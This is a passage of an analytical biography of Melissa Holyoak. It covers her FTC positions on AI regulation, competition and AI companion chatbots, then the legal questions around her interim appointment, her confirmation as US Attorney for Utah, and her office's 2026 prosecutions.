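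Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, one of the groups that had asked for stronger terms, called the decision "a green light for scammers" in the *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025). He said it sent Americans the message that large-scale deceptive content was acceptable if a technology company used AI to make it. That overstates the decision, since the FTC can still pursue people who post fake reviews and said it would continue to act against those who use AI to break the law. But the decision did make fake reviews harder to stop at the source. No court considered the original order or the reasons for cancelling it.

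### DoNotPay and false claims about AI

DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a lawyer's and had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. It agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional.

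All five commissioners supported the settlement, and they made it final by another 5–0 vote in January 2025. In her *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), which Khan joined, Holyoak argued that people can benefit from AI only if they can trust what companies claim about it. She did not want the case to discourage cheaper alternatives to lawyers, and cited a Utah programme that lets approved providers try new ways of delivering legal services.

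DoNotPay had allegedly misled its own customers, so the FTC did not have to argue about what other people might do with the product. This makes Holyoak's distinction fairly easy to apply. Its drawback is that a company can describe a harmful tool accurately. Rytr, for example, promised customers a tool that wrote reviews and delivered it.

The FTC has kept to roughly this distinction since she left. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes several cases over false claims about AI products, including one against the company Air AI that ended in a proposed $18 million judgment.

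### Her four-part approach

Holyoak had set out her general approach to AI eight days before the Rytr vote, in her speech to the advertising industry. She wanted the FTC to do four things:

1. Stop fraud that AI makes more effective. Cloned voices can help patients who have lost their own, but they also let criminals pose as a relative who needs money. She praised an FTC contest for ways to counter this, in which some winners had used AI to tell real voices from synthetic ones.
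2. Stop deception about what AI can do. She had voted that summer for a case against FBA Machine, which allegedly promised large earnings from "AI-powered" online shops that in fact left customers in debt.
3. Study how companies develop and use AI, and whether they comply with the laws the FTC enforces.
4. Treat AI as a matter of both consumer protection and competition, and look closely at dominant firms that become more dominant by concentrating AI tools and data.

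For the third she favoured 6(b) studies. These are named after the section of the FTC Act that lets the agency compel companies to supply information for research without accusing them of an offence. She warned against "salience bias", the assumption that a few visible problems are evidence of a larger one. She understood why people wanted "rules of the road" for AI, and said she would vigorously enforce them if Congress gave the FTC that job. But she did not think the FTC could write them on its own.

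### Privacy rules and training data

By April 2025, her party controlled the agency. Holyoak said in a keynote to privacy professionals, *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy* (2025), that the FTC would promote AI and "not hamper it with misguided enforcement actions or excessive regulation". She cited the Rytr dissents.

Much of her discussion concerned training data. Developers collect it from the web, take it from users of their other products, pay contractors to create it, or buy it from data brokers and rights holders. Holyoak asked how privacy rules affect this supply. Requiring users' consent might put all firms on an equal footing, or it might favour the biggest companies, which people know and may trust more with their data. She did not choose between these possibilities and wanted economists to study them.

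The Record's *FTC's Holyoak says agency will avoid 'excessive regulation' of AI development* contrasts Holyoak's position with Khan's. In February 2024, Khan said that sensitive health, location and browsing data should be "simply off limits for model training". Holyoak also wanted strong protection for sensitive data, especially against sale to foreign adversaries, but did not propose a similar limit on training.

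Holyoak noted that state legislators had recently introduced over 500 bills related to AI, but did not say which ones worried her. The FTC and the Justice Department were then collecting information on regulations that harm competition, and she urged her audience to report any burdens that kept new firms out.

Holyoak also discussed a January 2025 FTC staff report on partnerships between AI developers and the large cloud companies that supply their computing power. The report came from an earlier 6(b) study. She had supported the report, though she dissented in part, and said it had improved the agency's understanding of the business.

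### Competition between AI companies

In June 2025 she gave another keynote, *Antitrust and AI* (2025), about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other AI products. Holyoak described herself as a believer in the technology. She thought competition among its developers was intense but doubted it would last, because foundation models are very expensive to build and tend to attract more users and outside developers as they improve. Markets like this usually end up with a few large firms. To her knowledge, nobody was yet making a profit from foundation models alone, and she expected pressure to consolidate once investors tired of the losses.

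She was particularly wary of a strategy that economists call "open early, closed late". A company offers developers cheap and generous access to its model so that they build their products on it. Once the company dominates the market and developers depend on the model, it restricts access or raises the price. Holyoak said AI was clearly still in the open phase.

AI also makes it difficult to tell who competes with whom, which is usually the hardest question in a modern antitrust case. A foundation model could supply a search engine, photo editor or medical practice and also compete with it.

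She proposed watching the market and suing firms that unlawfully exclude rivals. She opposed rules that set the number of competitors or their prices in advance, because she thought officials would probably guess wrong and might help a foreign firm win. The weakness of this approach is that the market may, by her own account, consolidate quickly, and a lawsuit may come too late to restore competition once developers depend on one company.

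A foreign government might also subsidise an AI company to sell below cost. Holyoak said this could be good for consumers but could threaten national security if the company used its low prices to collect Americans' data.

She did not discuss loss of control over AI systems or catastrophic risk in this speech, her September 2024 speech, her April keynote or her statements on Rytr, DoNotPay and AI companions. In the Rytr dissent she joined, Ferguson noted that "doomsayers" warn that AI might threaten the survival of human civilisation, and wrote that the FTC should not give in to "panic or hype". That dissent was about product reviews, so her joining it is weak evidence of her own view of that risk.

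### The study of AI companions

Holyoak wanted the FTC to look more closely at chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. She called for research on chatbots and children in her April keynote, and again at an FTC workshop in June. On 11 September 2025 the agency voted 3–0 to begin a 6(b) study. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

In her statement that day, Holyoak said she was concerned by reports of "alarming interactions" between chatbots and young users. According to other reports, employees had warned their companies that they were releasing the products without doing enough to protect children. Her sources included newspaper articles about chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors.

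The FTC asked the companies:

- which age groups use the chatbots, for how long, and which characters each group likes most
- how common sexually themed conversations with minors are
- whether the companies restrict access by age or offer parental controls
- whether they handle personal data differently depending on a user's age
- how they test for harmful effects, monitor them and try to reduce them

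A few shocking news stories could easily produce the salience bias that Holyoak had warned about a year earlier. The questions about how many young people use these products, and how often the conversations turn sexual, were a way to check whether the stories were typical. She said she looked forward to reviewing the answers, but left for Utah less than ten weeks later, before the FTC had published any findings.

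## United States Attorney for Utah since November 2025

Holyoak left the FTC on 17 November 2025, the day Attorney General Pam Bondi appointed her interim US Attorney for Utah. Her FTC term had already expired, and her departure left only Ferguson and Meador on the five-seat commission.

Ferguson predicted in a tribute published by the FTC (2025) that Holyoak would be "a fearless champion" of the people of Utah and of President Trump's agenda. Holyoak said in *Melissa Holyoak Appointed Interim United States Attorney for the District of Utah* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Utah, 2025) that she looked forward to working with federal, tribal, state and local partners to keep people safe and uphold the rule of law. The new job gave her a staff of prosecutors but less independence, because a US Attorney works under the attorney general. As an FTC commissioner, she could vote against the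 chair and publish her reasons, and often did.

Utah had been without a Senate-confirmed US Attorney since Trina Higgins, a Biden appointee, resigned in February 2025. Felice John Viti, a former FBI agent, then ran the office as acting US Attorney, according to Castle Country Radio.

### The law on temporary US Attorneys

Confirming a US Attorney can take many months, so two statutes provide for temporary ones. Section 546 of the federal judicial code covers only US Attorneys, while the Vacancies Act covers Senate-confirmed posts across the executive branch. The Justice Department maintains that it can use either. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Interim and Acting U.S. Attorneys Raise Open Legal Questions* (2025).

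| Route | Who chooses | How long it lasts | In Holyoak's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim appointment (section 546) | The attorney general | 120 days | 17 November 2025 to 17 March 2026 |
| Court appointment (section 546) | The district's federal judges | Until someone fills the vacancy permanently | The judges declined |
| Acting service (Vacancies Act) | The office's First Assistant by default, or another eligible official the president picks | 210 days, or 300 around a change of president, and longer while a nomination is pending | Her nomination appears to have ruled it out |
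| Full appointment | The president, with the Senate's consent | Four years | Since 28 May 2026 |

Congress dropped the 120-day limit in 2006 and restored it a year later. Supporters of the limit argued that a deadline gives the president a practical reason to nominate someone. Under the *Preserving United States Attorney Independence Act of 2007*, the district court "may appoint" a US Attorney once the 120 days are over, but it does not have to.

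### The 120th day

Counting from 17 November, Holyoak's 120 days ended on 17 March 2026. That day, Bondi gave her the title of First Assistant United States Attorney, which normally belongs to the office's second-in-command.

The Justice Department's biography of Holyoak gives the date her title changed but not the reason. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Don’t Extend Term of Utah US Attorney Awaiting Senate Vote* (2026) reports that her interim term expired that Tuesday and that Utah's federal judges had declined to extend it, which explains why she moved to a lower title.

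Judges in several other districts had already refused to keep Trump's interim appointees. According to Bloomberg Law, Utah's judges were the first to do so in a Republican-leaning state, and the first anywhere to reject an appointee close to Senate confirmation. The Justice Department and a spokesperson for Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticised the decision.

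Michael Fragoso made the fullest case against the judges in the conservative magazine *National Review*. AlterNet's *Critics howl as red state Republicans turn on Trump appointee* (2026) quotes his argument at length. He wrote that nobody could reasonably question Holyoak's qualifications, that both of Utah's senators supported her, and that she was "cruising to imminent confirmation". He said the refusal usurped the power of the president and the Senate.

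Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, defended the judges in the Washington Examiner's *Tensions and deadlocks over Trump’s US attorney picks hit fever pitch*. He said the statute allows judges to extend an appointment but does not require them to. He also suggested that they did not want to choose someone the administration might fire within a day, as it had done to several court appointees elsewhere.

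Tobias is right about the statute, and "usurpation" is an odd word for judges who appointed nobody and left the choice to the president and the Senate. But his second point doesn't fit Utah well, because the administration wanted Holyoak in the job and would have had no reason to fire her if the judges had picked her. Fragoso's complaint that the refusal was imprudent is stronger than his claim that it was a power grab.

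### What a First Assistant could do

When a US Attorney's post is vacant, the First Assistant normally becomes acting US Attorney automatically. Holyoak probably could not, because the Vacancies Act generally bars a person from acting in a post to which the president has nominated them, and Trump had nominated her on 29 January. The exception is for people who were First Assistant for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy, but Holyoak joined the office nine months after Higgins resigned.

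The department called her First Assistant rather than acting US Attorney, which suggests that it relied on the attorney general's power to delegate most of a US Attorney's duties to someone else in the office. Bondi gave the same title that month to Brad Schimel, whose interim term in Wisconsin had also run out, and said it would let him keep overseeing the office's operations.

Holyoak's name continued to appear first on the Utah office's court papers. On 1 April, for example, *Supplemental Response to Order to Show Cause* (Holyoak and Auchter, 2026) answered a federal judge on behalf of Bondi and the homeland security secretary. The head of an office is routinely named on its filings, so this does not show that she worked on the case herself.

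Bondi might instead have tried a second interim appointment. In 1987 a trial court said that this seemed reasonable when a nomination was pending and the district's judges had expressly declined to appoint anyone, which is close to what happened in Utah. But in August 2025 a New Jersey court ruled that the attorney general's interim appointments can last only 120 days in total.

Using the First Assistant title this way is also legally risky. In Nevada, Sigal Chattah resigned as interim US Attorney just before her 120 days were up, became First Assistant, and then claimed the acting role. *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight* (Sutherland, 2026) explains that the move kept Nevada's judges from replacing her. An appeals court upheld her disqualification in August 2026. Holyoak's case is stronger because she served out her 120 days, which gave the judges their chance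 to choose someone, and she did not call herself acting US Attorney.

The second difference may not be enough. After losing a similar case from New York that August, the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to hear it. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Duva and colleagues ask whether somebody who becomes First Assistant after the vacancy arises can be the acting officer, and whether somebody who is not the acting officer can still receive all the duties that the law allows others to perform. The second question describes Holyoak's position fairly well.

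The question of whether she served lawfully matters for only about ten weeks of her tenure, from 17 March until she took the oath on 28 May. The Nevada and New York rulings do not bind courts in Utah, which is in a different federal circuit. Even where a court finds that a prosecutor served unlawfully, the charges may survive. The trial court in Nevada refused to dismiss the indictments, and the Ninth Circuit (2026) held that it did not yet have jurisdiction to hear the defendants' appeals of that refusal. But in November 2025 a judge in Virginia dismissed the cases against former FBI director James Comey and New York Attorney General Letitia James because the interim US Attorney there was serving unlawfully.

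### Confirmation

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved Holyoak's nomination on 12 March 2026, five days before her interim term ended. Its *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) records a 12–10 vote, with all the Republicans in favour. The full Senate took another two months to act. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had slowed confirmations by placing a blanket hold on nominees. In March, interim or acting prosecutors were running 62 of the country's 93 US Attorney's offices.

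Republicans got around the delay by voting on nominees in groups. This took two steps, which explains why sources disagree about the date of her confirmation. On 11 May the Senate voted 46–45 for a resolution allowing it to consider a list of nominations together, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 773* (2026). Patience (2026), in *Former FTC Commissioner Confirmed as U.S. Attorney in Utah*, mistook that vote for the confirmation. The Senate confirmed her on 18 May by 46–43, according to its *Vote Summary* (2026), so the date given by the U.S. Department of Justice is correct.

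The narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of Holyoak, because the same vote confirmed 48 other people, including 12 US Attorneys, several ambassadors and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Senator Mike Lee of Utah voted yes. Utah's other senator, John Curtis, had supported her nomination but was one of 11 senators who did not vote.

Holyoak took the oath on 28 May for a four-year term. She thanked Trump and the Senate for trusting her to lead the office in her home state (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Utah, *Melissa Holyoak Sworn in as United States Attorney*, 2026).

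### Cases in 2026

Much of the office's work is prosecuting ordinary federal crime. In late September it announced a 20-year sentence for a man who supplied fentanyl that killed a Utah resident. It also announced a 13-month sentence for the last defendant in a series of baggage thefts at Salt Lake City's airport. Four other cases from 2026 drew attention because they involved immigration, religious hatred or elections. The charges in all four are allegations.

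In June, prosecutors charged two court clerks in Logan, in northern Utah, with obstructing immigration proceedings. Officials say the clerks helped a person with a warrant escape the courthouse and evade arrest by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to FOX 13 News' *Two Logan court clerks charged with obstructing immigration proceedings* (2026).

Holyoak's own part is clearest in a case about alleged online threats to a synagogue. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Utah's *Media Advisory* (2026) listed her as a speaker at a press conference on 22 October to announce charges against a Utah man. The office accused him of an attempted hate crime and other offences after he allegedly threatened the synagogue in 2025. The other listed speakers were an FBI official, the police chief of Ogden and Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's civil rights division.

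In September, the Justice Department announced that a federal grand jury had indicted a Utah postal worker for delaying or destroying mail, a felony. He allegedly threw hundreds of undelivered ballots for the June primary into a church dumpster in Eagle Mountain. Gehrke (2026) reported in *Trump's Justice Department just announced scores of election-related charges* that he had been filling in for a colleague and told investigators he felt "overwhelmed" and had acted out of "laziness".

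Officials announced the case in Washington. Trent McCotter, the acting deputy attorney general, said it showed that "voting fraud is real". He and his colleagues used the case to defend Trump's limits on mail voting, a week after the Supreme Court left a block on those limits in place, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah postal worker allegedly threw away ballots* (2026).

The case only weakly supports that argument. The charge concerns mail, not fraud, and if the man's explanation is true, he was not trying to influence the election. But the case shows that one careless carrier can keep ballots from hundreds of people, which is a weakness in a state where about 95% of voters used mail ballots in 2026.

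**The noncitizen voting charge.** On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, the Justice Department said it had charged 63 people in 15 states with voting illegally. One was a Samoan citizen and lawful permanent US resident who allegedly voted in Utah in 2024. Officers arrested the accused in Alaska in late October. At a hearing on 30 October, the accused denied the charge, and the court assigned a public defender and ordered the accused released. The charge is a misdemeanour with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $100,000 fine.

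Todd Blanche, by then attorney general, called the 63 cases "the largest surge of voter-fraud arrests" since Trump returned to office, and said such prosecutions would restore confidence in elections. The New York Times contacted some of the people charged around the country. Some had believed they could vote, because of language barriers or because a canvasser had approached them.

Noncitizen voting is very rare in Utah. A state audit in May 2026 checked more than two million voter registrations and found 27 alleged noncitizens and 25 possible ones. About 13 of them had cast ballots, or fewer than one for every 150,000 registrations.
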